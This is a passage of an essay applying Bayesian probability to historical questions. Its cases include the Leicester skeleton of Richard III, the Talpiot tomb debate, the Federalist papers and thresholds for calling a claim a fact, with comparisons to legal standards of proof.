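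The Y chromosome passes from father to son, and the results from it counted against the skeleton being Richard's. Five living men descend, on paper, from Richard's great-great-grandfather Edward III through the fifth Duke of Beaufort, and none of them matched the skeleton. But there are 19 father–son links between Richard and the duke, and the match would fail if the recorded father in any of them was not the biological father. At a rate of about 0.9 per cent per link, the chance of at least one such break is 0.16. If the skeleton is someone else's, a mismatch is almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.16. The rarity of the skeleton's Y-chromosome type makes no difference, because after a break Richard is as likely as a stranger to have that type.

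A mismatch therefore divides the odds by about six, which is small compared with a ratio of 478. One of the five living men also did not match the other four, so that family's line of descent had been broken within the last four generations.

King and colleagues call an assumption conservative if it lowers the likelihood ratio. They chose a lower rate of false paternity than other published estimates. A rate of 2 per cent per link would have given the mismatch a ratio of about 0.32. They chose a high mutation rate, which makes the match with Ibsen less probable if the skeleton is Richard's. They counted only short stretches of mitochondrial DNA, although the whole sequence matched. They also set aside a European database of 26,127 people that contained no match. Including it would have raised the ratio from 478 to 6,847.

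A prior of 1 in 40 is odds of 1 to 39. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 6.7 million gives about 172,000 to 1, a probability of 0.999994. A prior of 0.5 gives 0.9999999. With the 1 in 40 prior, the genetic evidence alone would give a probability of only about 0.67, so most of the support comes from the bones.

The multiplication assumes that the lines of evidence are independent, but some may not be. Men in their early thirties are more likely than most people to die of battle wounds, so the ratio for age and sex may overlap with the ratio for wounds. This hardly affects the result, because leaving out age and sex still gives a ratio of about 1.3 million. A relative of Richard with the same mitochondrial DNA would be a more serious alternative. The team reconstructed his family network at the time of Bosworth to rule out such people as far as it could.

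### Six names in a Jerusalem tomb

In 1980 builders in East Talpiot, a district of Jerusalem, uncovered a tomb containing ten ossuaries, limestone boxes for the bones of the dead. Six had inscriptions. One read "Jesus son of Joseph" and another "Judah son of Jesus". Three had single names: Marya, a form of Mary; Matya, short for Matthew; and Yoseh, a form of Joseph similar to the name of one of Jesus's brothers in Mark's Gospel. The sixth, in Greek, is usually read as "Mariamenou, also called Mara".

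In 2007 a film and a book presented a tomb as that of Jesus's family. The journal editorial *Statistics and "The lost tomb of Jesus"* (2008) recounts that they credited the statistician Andrey Feuerverger with calculating odds of 1 in 600 that all six names found there would appear together in one tomb. Even if that figure were correct, the odds that the tomb was Jesus's would also depend on the prior and on how likely his family's tomb was to contain those names, so they would not necessarily be 600 to 1 in favour.

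*Statistical analysis of an archeological find* (Feuerverger 2008) sets out a more careful version. From a lexicon of Jewish names of the period, Feuerverger estimated that about one man in 25 was called Jesus and one in 11 Joseph. He gave each relevant name a value equal to its frequency, or to the frequency of a rarer form if he thought that form suited a member of the family. He gave the name Matthew no weight either way. After multiplying the values and adjusting for family relationships, he calculated that about one in 1,821,000 random tombs of the same layout would have a score at least as surprising. Since there were about 1,100 comparable tombs near Jerusalem, the chance that any of them would have such a score by luck was about 1 in 1,655.

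He then used Bayes's theorem. If one of the 1,100 tombs belonged to the family, the prior odds that it was this one are 1 to 1,099. Let θ be the probability that the family's real tomb would contain names at least as surprising as these. The likelihood ratio is θ × 1,821,000, so the posterior odds are about 1,657 × θ. With θ at 1 the credence is 0.9994, and with θ at 0.1 it is still 0.994.

But θ could be much smaller. Suppose such a surprising result required Jesus to be in an inscribed box, his mother to appear as Marya, his brother as Yoseh, and Mary Magdalene to be there under an unusual Greek name. If each of these had a probability of 0.1 given the others, θ would be 0.0001 and the credence would be about 0.14.

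Höfling and Wasserman (2008), in their discussion of the paper, kept the prior of 1 in 1,100 but estimated the probability of the actual names by weighting each relative's chance of being in the tomb. Their neutral weights gave a credence of 0.034, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 39. Treating the unusual form of the name Mary as eight times more probable in this family than in others raised the credence to 0.218. It reached 0.641 only when they assumed that Jesus and his mother were certainly in the tomb and chose weights that effectively ignored Matthew and Judah.

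They also asked how often people would find some tomb that looked interesting. If each of the roughly 100 excavated tombs had six inscriptions, the chance that at least one tomb would name a Jesus and three or more people from a list including Mary, James and Joseph was between 16 and 39 per cent.

In his discussion of the paper, Randall Ingermanson (2008) started from the number of men instead of the number of tombs. He used an estimate that 36,420 adult men died in Jerusalem in the relevant period. If 4 per cent were called Jesus and 8.8 per cent of fathers were called Joseph, about 128 of these men were named "Jesus son of Joseph". One of them was Jesus of Nazareth, so the prior for the man in the tomb is 1 in 128. This is higher than 1 in 1,100 only because it already takes the "Jesus son of Joseph" inscription into account. The other evidence raised the credence to at most about 2 per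 cent, a likelihood ratio of less than 3. The highest credence he obtained under any assumptions was 5.67 per cent.

| Assumption | Feuerverger | Höfling and Wasserman, neutral case | Ingermanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 1,100 tombs | 1 in 1,100 tombs | 1 in 128 men |
| "Mariamenou" | Suits Mary Magdalene and about one Mary in 44 | Could be any Mary | Could be any Mary |
| "Judah son of Jesus" | Neutral | Father's name ignored | Counts against |
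| Jesus in a rock-cut tomb | No penalty | No penalty | Less likely than for other men |
| Credence | 0.994 to 0.9994 | 0.034 | About 0.02 at most |

Ingermanson counted the son against the identification because a son of Jesus would probably have become prominent in the early movement, as Jesus's brothers did. He accepted the archaeologist Jodi Magness's argument that a poor man would have had a simple trench grave. He also thought a family headed by a Joseph was more likely than usual to include a Yoseh, because a son named after his father would probably use a different form of the name.

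The Greek inscription made the most difference. Feuerverger acknowledged from the start that his result was not significant without the link to Mary Magdalene. That link came from Simcha Jacobovici, co-author of the 2007 book, who thought the scholar François Bovon had identified "Mariamne" as her real name, but Bovon publicly denied believing this. Feuerverger therefore conceded in his *Rejoinder* (2008) that his method could not show the find to be statistically significant. He added that he had never claimed the tomb was probably the family's. Two specialists had meanwhile read the inscription as "Mariam, also known as Mara", in which case it might not contain the rare name.

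Kadane (2008), in a further discussion of the find, was not troubled that the Bayesian replies gave different answers. He compared the method to grammar, which helps a reader understand a sentence without obliging them to agree with it. Here, the method lets the reader see that the disagreement is mostly about a woman's name and who would have been buried with whom.

### Knowing what to look for

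Mortera and Vicard (2008), in their discussion of the paper, doubted that the names in a tomb are independent, since parents often name children after relatives. They also compared the tomb with a grave opened in Ekaterinburg, Russia, in 1991, where scientists identified the last tsar and his family partly by comparing their DNA with that of living relatives, including the Duke of Edinburgh. Jesus's family has no known descendants, so DNA could show that the people in the tomb were not related in the right way, but not who they were.

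The Leicester team could test living relatives and compare the find with records made long before the dig, which gave the king's age, his uneven shoulders, his death in battle and the church where he was buried. Nobody had a list of the names to expect in Jesus's family tomb. Feuerverger tried to choose the relevant names as if he had not seen the inscriptions, but admitted that he could not prove he had succeeded.

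A later discovery shows how hard this is. In 2010 a team drilled into a neighbouring tomb and explored it with a camera on a robotic arm. *The tomb next door* (Feuerverger 2013) describes an ossuary there with a carving that may show a fish spitting out Jonah, a story Christians later used as a symbol of resurrection. Others think the carving shows a jar or a monument. Feuerverger doubted that any hypothesis formed in advance could have covered such a find. Nobody can say how likely an ordinary tomb was to contain a suggestive carving without knowing which other carvings people would have found equally suggestive.

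### Allowing for a flawed argument

Feuerverger's figure of 1 in 1,655 allowed for a coincidence of names, but not for someone having misunderstood Bovon. The blogger Scott Alexander drew the general distinction in a 2010 essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent more than a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside the argument also takes into account that election models are sometimes badly wrong, so it should be much lower.

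Let p be the probability that an argument gives to a claim H, s the chance that the argument is sound, and q the credence that H would deserve if it were not. Then

P(H) = sp + (1 − s)q

For the skeleton, with p = 0.999994, s = 0.999 and q = 0.5, this gives

0.999 × 0.999994 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9995

The odds drop from about 172,000 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1. Starting from the higher published figure of 0.9999999 gives almost exactly the same answer, because nearly all the remaining doubt now comes from the chance of a flaw. The correction hardly matters for less extreme figures. For example, the credence of 0.83 in the town hall fire would fall only to about 0.8297.

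In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) developed the same formula for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the true figure is just over one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument was most likely flawed. Ord and his coauthors point out that the same reasoning applies to probabilities very close to 1.

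They also warn that conservative estimates do not solve this problem. Choosing a cautious value for a mutation rate protects against error in that rate, but not against a mislabelled sample. King and colleagues say that their figures are "almost certainly lower than justified by the evidence". That is reasonable if the only errors are in the inputs they considered.

### How to choose s

Ord and colleagues break the chance that an argument is sound into three parts, for its theory, its model and its calculations:

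s = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculations also fail for more ordinary reasons. About 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses given in hospitals are wrong, and one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11 per cent of statistical results.

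Retraction rates also help estimate how often an argument is flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum for the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues discuss a roughly 30-step argument for the safety of a particle collider, where even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

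These rates are only a starting point, because many mistakes barely affect the result. If a mistake had made the Leicester ratio ten times too high, the corrected posterior from the sceptical prior would still be about 0.99994. For this formula, an argument should count as unsound only if its errors are large enough to make p useless, so s is higher than the proportion of papers without mistakes.

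The result can also change s. Suppose that 99 in 100 methods for identifying tombs are sound, and that a sound method gives a spectacular result for only one tomb in 1,000, because so few tombs are the right one. If a flawed method gives such a result one time in 100, then a spectacular result lowers the chance that the method is sound from 0.99 to about 0.91. The unanimous witnesses in a biased identity parade raised the same problem. In Leicester, a spectacular result was less suspicious because there was a fair chance beforehand that the skeleton was Richard's.

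### How to choose q

If an argument is flawed, q should be the credence that the remaining evidence supports. The value of 0.5 is only a convenient example, because a flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion as likely as not. If the flaw invalidated all the evidence from the Leicester skeleton, q should return to the prior, perhaps 0.025. If it affected only the DNA, the bones would still support a much higher figure.

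| Chance that the argument is sound | q = 0.025 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.999 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.99994 | 0.99998 |

The choice of q matters a great deal for the Talpiot tomb. If Feuerverger's argument fails completely, the tomb is one of about 1,100, so q is about 0.001. Someone who accepted his figure of 0.9994 but gave the argument only a 5 per cent chance of being sound would have a credence of about 0.05. Using 0.5 for q would raise this to about 0.52, but that would be like assuming that half of all Jerusalem tombs belonged to Jesus's family.

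### Mosteller and Wallace on the Federalist papers

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace had to deal with extreme odds in one of the earliest large Bayesian studies, *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963). Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the Federalist papers in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the United States Constitution, and published them under the name "Publius". Hamilton and Madison each had a claim to the same twelve papers. Mosteller and Wallace compared how often the two men used common words. They began with even odds for each disputed paper, so that historians could substitute their own.

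According to a report on Time's *Education* page, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. Suppose a disputed 2,000-word paper does not contain the word. If each man used it at random at his own steady rate, the probability of this is about 0.0025 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.72 if Madison did. The absence of one word therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 290 in Madison's favour, and a few more such words would take the odds into the millions.

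But writers do not use words at a steady rate. If one in 20 of Hamilton's papers lacked "upon", the ratio would be only about 14. The arithmetic was correct in both cases, but the first model greatly underestimated the probability that Hamilton would write a paper without the word.

Mosteller and Wallace questioned their own odds. Their later book has a section titled "Can the odds be believed?", and the contents list published by the bookseller Booktopia also mentions percentage reductions in the log odds. Cutting the log odds by a fifth, for example, turns 60 decibels into 48, or a million to one into about 63,000 to one. This correction is sensible when many small pieces of evidence overlap or the model exaggerates each of them. The formula with s and q accounts for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong, which this correction does not.

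*Remarks on Bayesian studies from 1963* notes that they also recommended recalculating with different priors. In their final results, they attributed eleven of the disputed papers to Madison and put the odds that he had written the twelfth at 80 to 1.

Changing the prior odds between two authors cannot help if neither wrote the text alone. *The Authorship of Federalist 55* points out that the main analysis treated every paper as the work of either Hamilton or Madison, although the two had written three others together. For No. 55, one set of words gave odds of 330 to 1 for Madison. Suppose joint authorship had a prior probability of 0.05, with the rest split evenly between Hamilton alone and Madison alone. Suppose also that these words were half as probable under joint authorship as under Madison alone. The credence that Madison wrote the paper alone would then be about 0.95, although he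 would still be 330 times as probable as Hamilton to be the sole author.

### Why one cap does not fit every belief

If someone used s = 0.999 and q = 0.5 for every claim, no credence could exceed 0.9995. They would have to allow a 1 in 2,000 chance that Napoleon never existed, however many graves, letters and state papers turned up. They would also have trouble with lotteries. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that if people could not correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, they could not run lotteries.

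When several arguments support the same claim, q should be the credence that the others support if one fails, not a fixed value. Suppose two arguments would each make a claim practically certain if sound, and each has an independent 0.001 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the claim would deserve a credence of 0.5 in that case, its overall credence is 0.9999995. A third argument of the same kind reduces the remaining doubt to one in two billion.

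Ord and colleagues found a good example of layered arguments in a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, where each argument covered some of the ways in which the earlier ones could fail. The study first argued that any black holes the machine made would quickly evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous while natural ones made by cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge. Known physics suggests that they could not. If they did lose their charge, the survival of old, dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

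The Leicester evidence can be split in a similar way, into an argument from the bones and an argument from the DNA. Suppose that, after seeing the results, each has an independent 0.999 chance of being sound, and that a flawed argument tells us nothing. From the sceptical prior of 1 in 40, the four possibilities are:

| What is sound | Probability | Credence that the skeleton is Richard's |
|---|---|---|
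| Both arguments | 0.998001 | 0.999994 |
| Only the bones | 0.000999 | 0.9995 |
| Only the DNA | 0.000999 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.000001 | 0.025 |

Multiplying each credence by its probability and adding the results gives about 0.9997, a little higher than the 0.9995 from treating all the evidence as one argument with q = 0.5. Almost all the remaining doubt comes from the case in which the evidence from the bones is misleading and only the DNA is left, since the DNA's ratio of 79 is too weak to persuade a sceptic.

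The conservative treatment of the DNA therefore matters more than it seemed. With the European database, the genetic ratio would be about 1,100 instead of 79. If both arguments are sound, the larger ratio makes little difference, because the credence was already 0.999994. But if the bones are misleading, it raises the credence from 0.67 to about 0.97, and the overall credence rises to about 0.99996.

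Flaws that affect both arguments at once would still need to be considered separately. The most obvious is a mistake about the site. The prior of 1 in 40 depends on the archaeologists having found the right church. If they dug up some other building and the prior should have been 1 in 10,000, the combined ratio of 6.7 million would still give a credence of about 0.9985.

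## What probability is enough to call something a fact

A museum that labels the Leicester skeleton "Richard III" is very unlikely to be wrong. The decision is harder for a local historian writing about the town hall, because the credence that it burned down in 1540 was 0.83. The historian could state the fire as fact, call it probable, or leave it out.

Carrier (2012), in *Bayes' Theorem and the Modern Historian*, raises what he calls the Threshold Problem against the criteria that New Testament scholars use to test stories about Jesus. Multiple attestation favours a story that several independent sources tell, and embarrassment favours one that early Christians would rather have left out. Carrier asks how many criteria a story must meet, whether they all carry the same weight, and what to do when the evidence conflicts. Even if meeting each criterion makes a story more likely, he asks how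 likely it must be before a historian may treat it as practically certain, or even as probable. He thinks nobody who discusses the criteria has made any progress on this.

Likelihood ratios account for the weight of each piece of evidence, including contrary evidence. But Bayes's theorem doesn't determine whether a posterior of, say, 0.97 is enough to call something a fact. Carrier writes only that some probabilities are too low to warrant belief, that much higher ones do warrant it, and that belief comes in many degrees.

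### The lottery and the preface

The simplest answer is the *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, which holds that a rational person believes a claim exactly when their credence in it reaches some threshold. The threshold has to be above 0.5, or a person could believe both a claim and its denial. A threshold of 1 would leave historians with almost nothing to believe. Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961 that lotteries pose a problem for thresholds in between.

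Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so a Lockean believes that it will lose, and believes the same of every other ticket. If rational people may join their beliefs with "and", this person also believes that every ticket will lose, while being certain that one will win. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 only means that the example needs 100,000 tickets. (This is a different puzzle from Laplace's, where a witness announces the winning number.)

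*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who knowingly holds beliefs that cannot all be true. The author believes each statement in their book, but also believes that at least one is false, because readers have found mistakes in earlier books. Some authors admit this in their prefaces. The mathematician R. L. Wilder's preface of 1952, for example, mentions "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". One could say that nobody really believes a lottery ticket will lose, only that it very probably will, but this reply is less convincing when applied to an author's belief in the statements in their own book.

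Suppose a history book makes 500 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.99. About five of them should be false. The chance that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The credence that the book contains a mistake is therefore about 0.993, which is also above the threshold. Each claim would need a credence of about 0.9986 for the book to have even a one in two chance of containing no mistakes.

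The expected number of mistakes, five, does not depend on the claims being independent, but the 0.7 per cent chance of no mistakes does. If all 500 claims came from one chronicle, with a 1 per cent chance that they were all false and a 99 per cent chance that they were all true, the book would still have five expected mistakes, but its chance of containing none would be 99 per cent.

### Giving up the "and"

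In 1965, Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set. It is hard to see which ones, because the author does not know where the mistakes are, and withdrawing the preface would be overconfident.

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, is more willing to accept that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. He concludes that the rule allowing people to join uncertain conclusions with "and" is unreliable, and partly restores it as a "lossy" rule. The doubt about the joined claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts. If two claims each have a credence of at least 0.99, the credence that both are true is at least 0.98, whether or not they are independent. For ten such claims it is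 at least 0.90, and for a hundred or more there is no guaranteed minimum above zero.

This suits the way people use history books. A reader who takes three claims from the book can have a credence of at least 0.97 that all three are true, and nobody needs all 500 at once. An argument that depends on many of the claims together has to be given its own credence, as Plantinga warned.

Other philosophers give up the threshold. Richard Jeffrey thought that credences could replace beliefs. On this view, the author has a credence of 0.99 in each of the 500 claims and 0.007 that all of them are true, which is consistent. But the historian still has to choose words, and someone who reads that the town hall burned down cannot recover the historian's credence of 0.83.

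### Credence that stays high

Leitgeb, in *The Stability of Belief*, keeps both the threshold and the "and". On his account, a rational person believes a claim only if their credence in it is stably high. One version of the test requires

P(X | Y) > 1/2

for every Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. In the lottery, the claim that ticket 7 will lose fails. If someone learned that the winner was either 7 or 8, the credence that 7 lost would fall from 0.999 to 0.5. The same goes for every other ticket, so the person believes only that some ticket will win.

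The test is simpler when there are a limited number of possibilities, each with a probability above zero. Each possibility in which X is true must be more probable than all those in which X is false combined. For the anonymous pamphlet, the credences were 0.5 for Smith, 0.3 for Jones and 0.2 for Brown. A historian may believe that Smith or Jones wrote it, because each is more probable than Brown. If Smith turned out to have died too early, the credence in "Smith or Jones" would still be 0.6. Under this test, the historian should not believe that Smith or Brown wrote it, although that has a credence of 0.7, because without Smith it would fall to 0.4.

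The test is much more restrictive for the history book. The chance that 68 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, are all true is about 0.505, so the historian may believe all 68. A 69th claim brings the chance just below one half, and the historian may then believe nothing stronger than that at least two of the 69 are true. For all 500 claims in the book, the strongest permitted belief is that at least one is true.

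In Leitgeb's theory, what a person believes can depend on which possibilities they are distinguishing, so the historian may still believe each claim when considering it alone. But then the historian can lose beliefs about page 12 when thinking about the book as a whole. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* objects that the theory may be too sceptical for real life, and the example supports this objection. In practice, it seems more useful to apply a weaker test and ask what realistic discovery would bring the credence below one half. For example, a single laboratory report could lower credence in the authenticity of the forged Hitler Diaries that far.

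### When a statistic is the only evidence

Suppose good records show that 99 of a garrison's 100 soldiers took part in a massacre and one refused, but the refuser's name was not recorded. The credence that Private Weber, one of the 100, took part is 0.99, but many people would hesitate to state it as a fact. They would still hesitate if the garrison had numbered 10,000 and only one soldier had refused.

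Legal philosophers discuss a similar case, the blue bus paradox, in which a bus injures someone and the only evidence about who owned it is that one company runs most of the buses in town. The company is more likely than not to be responsible, but holding it liable on that evidence alone seems wrong to many people. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, calls the general difficulty the Proof Paradox.

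One explanation is that the garrison's records would be the same if Weber had been the man who refused. They supply a prior for every soldier but no evidence that distinguishes Weber from the others. If a witness reported seeing Weber shoot, the credence might be only 0.95, but the witness would probably not have reported this if Weber had refused. On this view, a belief about Weber requires evidence connected with him, however high the credence is.

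This rule is too strict to apply in every case. Historians assume that a particular medieval ploughman could not read because hardly any ploughmen could, and nobody objects. The rule seems to matter most when a false statement would wrong someone. A historian who named all 100 soldiers as murderers would certainly slander one of them. It is better to write that Weber belonged to a garrison in which all but one man took part, which is no less informative and is fair to him even if he was the exception.

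### A threshold from the costs of error

The massacre suggests that the threshold should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the credence in a claim, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pR, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R)

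An *acceptance threshold* is the credence above which someone treats a claim as a fact for some purpose. It depends on how bad it would be to accept a falsehood compared with failing to accept a truth. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If accepting a falsehood is 99 times worse, it is 0.99. The same claim can therefore count as a fact for one purpose but not another. How bad the mistakes are doesn't change the credence itself, which should already allow for a possible flaw in the argument for the claim.

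The formula also explains why the author with the preface can publish. The expected harm is 5A from publishing all 500 claims and 495R from leaving them all out, so publishing is better unless a false claim does more than 99 times as much harm as a missing true one.

The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With A at 10 and R at 1, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* gives the usual rounded figure of 0.90. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that this threshold protects the innocent but does too much harm to the victims of guilty people whom courts release. Ross reports that Laudan once suggested a threshold of about 0.65, which implies that convicting an innocent person is less than twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

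Ross objects that if crime became bad enough, Laudan's reasoning would justify imprisoning people on mere suspicion. There is a similar danger in history. If a government thought a founding legend held the country together, it might count rejecting the legend as 99 times worse than accepting a falsehood, and the formula would then let it accept the legend at a credence just above 0.01. A sensible restriction is that high stakes may raise the threshold for calling something a fact but never lower it below one half.

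The formula leaves out a third option. Ross notes that a historian, unlike a court, can conclude with a "maybe". Let S be the loss from leaving the question open. Accepting a claim is then better than leaving it open only when p is above 1 − S/A, and rejecting it is better only when p is below S/R. If either mistake carries a loss of 10 and leaving the question open carries a loss of 1, the historian should accept above 0.9, reject below 0.1, and say "maybe" in between. Without the "maybe" option, the threshold would be 0.5.

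### What judges mean by proof

The highest legal standard resembles an old standard for history. In *The Problem of Certainty and the Changing Status of Probable Proofs*, Shapiro describes how seventeenth-century English writers agreed that history could never be as certain as mathematics, but held that good witnesses could give it "moral certainty", the highest degree of probability. Bishop John Wilkins defined moral certainty in 1675 as assent to evidence so clear that it leaves no reasonable cause for doubt. Some English judges later used the same language when instructing juries.

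None of these writers gave a number, and courts still avoid giving one. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 American judges translated legal standards into percentages. The last column below shows how much worse a false acceptance would have to be than a false rejection, according to the cost formula.

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average | Implied A/R |
|---|---|---|---|
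| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54.4% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73.4% | 2.8 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 90.1% | 9.1 |

Preponderance means more likely than not, so any probability above 50 per cent should be enough. The judges' average is probably a little higher because the questionnaire used steps of five points, which made 55 the lowest answer above 50. The judges came from training conferences and were not a random sample, but their figure for reasonable doubt is close to the average of 90.3 per cent that McCauliff obtained from 195 federal judges in 1982.

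Averages hide a good deal of disagreement. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) also surveyed judges. About a third of them put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, which no evidence could reach, and another third put it at 80 per cent. Jurors in the same research gave averages of 7.9 out of 10 for reasonable doubt and 7.3 for preponderance of the evidence, so they saw little difference between the criminal and civil standards.

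Some judges think it is misguided to quantify reasonable doubt. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a robbery finding because the only witness had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan to show that judges require more than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify "a search for fool's gold". He had some reason to complain, because a court can't work out the probability of guilt from a witness's confidence without also knowing how often witnesses that confident are right and what the other evidence was.

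### Use the threshold once, at the end

Applying a probability threshold in the middle of an argument can cause errors. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, discuss an English case that Mostyn tried, so they are partly defending his own judgment. The question was whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. The only other possibilities were that a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or that nobody had and another nurse was mistaken.

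The lawyer for the local authority asked Mostyn to decide first whether anyone had turned it off. He supposed, as an example, that the probability was 55 per cent. Under what English lawyers call the binary method, a court treats a fact as certain once it is more likely than not, so the remaining 45 per cent would have vanished. If the student nurse was then a 60 to 40 favourite over the mother, the court would have found that the student did it. The actual probabilities are:

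- nobody turned it off: 0.45
- the student nurse did, by accident: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33
- the mother did, deliberately: 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22

The most probable explanation is that nobody turned off the oxygen, but the staged method had already ruled out this explanation. No explanation reaches a probability of one half, so the court should not find any of them proved.

The Court of Appeal later criticised this kind of reasoning in another case, relying on an earlier judgment that percentages for past events are an illusion because an event has either happened or not. Godfrey made the same objection about the Armada, but as the covered coin shows, we can give a probability to a settled event whose outcome we don't know. A historian who accepts that a letter is genuine at 0.55, and then that Smith wrote it at 0.6, makes a mistake that Mostyn avoided, which is to apply the threshold before the credence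 includes all the uncertain steps.

### Which standard suits history?

Tucker thinks the standard of proof should depend on the practical effects of knowledge. According to Canals Riera, Tucker argues in a 2025 book that a preponderance of the evidence is usually enough in history, as it is in civil cases. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt may be desirable when knowledge of the past can affect the present, as in investigations of recent war crimes. Tucker also insists that political considerations must not influence what historians judge to be probably true. This is consistent with the rule that stakes may raise the threshold but not lower it below one half.

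By the judges' figures, Tucker's two standards are roughly 0.54 and 0.90. The Polynesian voyage to America has a probability of 0.72 on the historian's numbers, so it would meet the lower standard. An equally probable accusation against a living officer would not meet the higher standard, which is surely right, since he could go to prison.

Preponderance seems a good standard for deciding which of two accounts to develop further, but it is a poor one for stating something without qualification. If a textbook contained only claims with a credence of 0.55, nearly half of them would be false, and readers would have no way of knowing this. Civil courts accept such a low standard because they must decide for one side, whereas a historian can simply add the word "probably".

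### Matching words to numbers

Historians already express probabilities in words. Carrier argues that a historian who calls a claim "implausible" surely means that its chance of being true is something closer to 1 per cent or less, not 10 per cent. But readers have to guess the number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to avoid this problem by assigning fixed probability ranges to seven phrases.

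The second column below is a proposal for historians, not an established convention. Several of the examples use invented figures.

| Credence | Proposed wording | IPCC phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | Plain statement | Virtually certain (over 99%) | The Leicester skeleton is Richard III's (0.9997) |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | "Almost certainly" | Very likely (over 90%) | Madison alone wrote Federalist No. 55 (0.95) |
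| 0.7 to 0.9 | "Probably" | Likely (over 66%) | The town hall burned down in 1540 (0.83) |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | "May have" | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Caesar said that the die was cast (0.41) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | "Probably not" | Unlikely (under 33%) | Polynesians reached America, on the botanist's figures (0.21) |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | "Almost certainly not" | Very unlikely (under 10%) | The Talpiot tomb is that of Jesus's family, on neutral weights (0.034) |
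| Below 0.01 | Plain denial | Exceptionally unlikely (under 1%) | The Leicester skeleton is someone else's (0.0003) |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "likely" is correct for any probability from 66 to 100 per cent. With separate bands, a reader can tell from the word roughly what probability is meant. The formula for leaving a question open gives a cut-off of 0.99 for a plain statement if a needless "almost certainly" does a hundredth of the harm of a false statement. That ratio seems about right for a reference book, because other writers will copy its plain statements without checking them. A cut-off of 0.95 might suit a newspaper article.

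Fixed meanings help only if readers know them. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a study in which David Budescu and colleagues asked 556 people what the IPCC's probability phrases meant. They took "very likely" to mean between 65 and 75 per cent, although the IPCC uses it for more than 90 per cent. Budescu's group found that people understood the phrases best when they saw them with the numbers.

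A historian can do this in one sentence. The evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon had a likelihood ratio of about 210, which raises even a prior of 0.5 to 0.995, while the probability that he said the die was cast was only 0.41. The sentence could therefore read, "Caesar crossed the Rubicon in January 49 BCE, and may have said that the die was cast (about 40 per cent)."

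## People who certainly existed but whose character is uncertain

Nobody doubts that the emperor Nero existed, but historians still argue about whether he was a monster or a fairly ordinary ruler with powerful enemies. The evidence for both his existence and his character comes largely from the same few books.

Accounts that disagree about a person's character can still be strong evidence that the person existed. In an invented example, a king's chaplain calls him generous, and an exiled nobleman calls him grasping. Both men were in a position to know who ruled the country, and neither would have written about a king who didn't exist. If the king's existence makes each account 50 times as probable as it would be otherwise, and the two men wrote independently, the combined likelihood ratio for his existence is 50 × 50 = 2,500.

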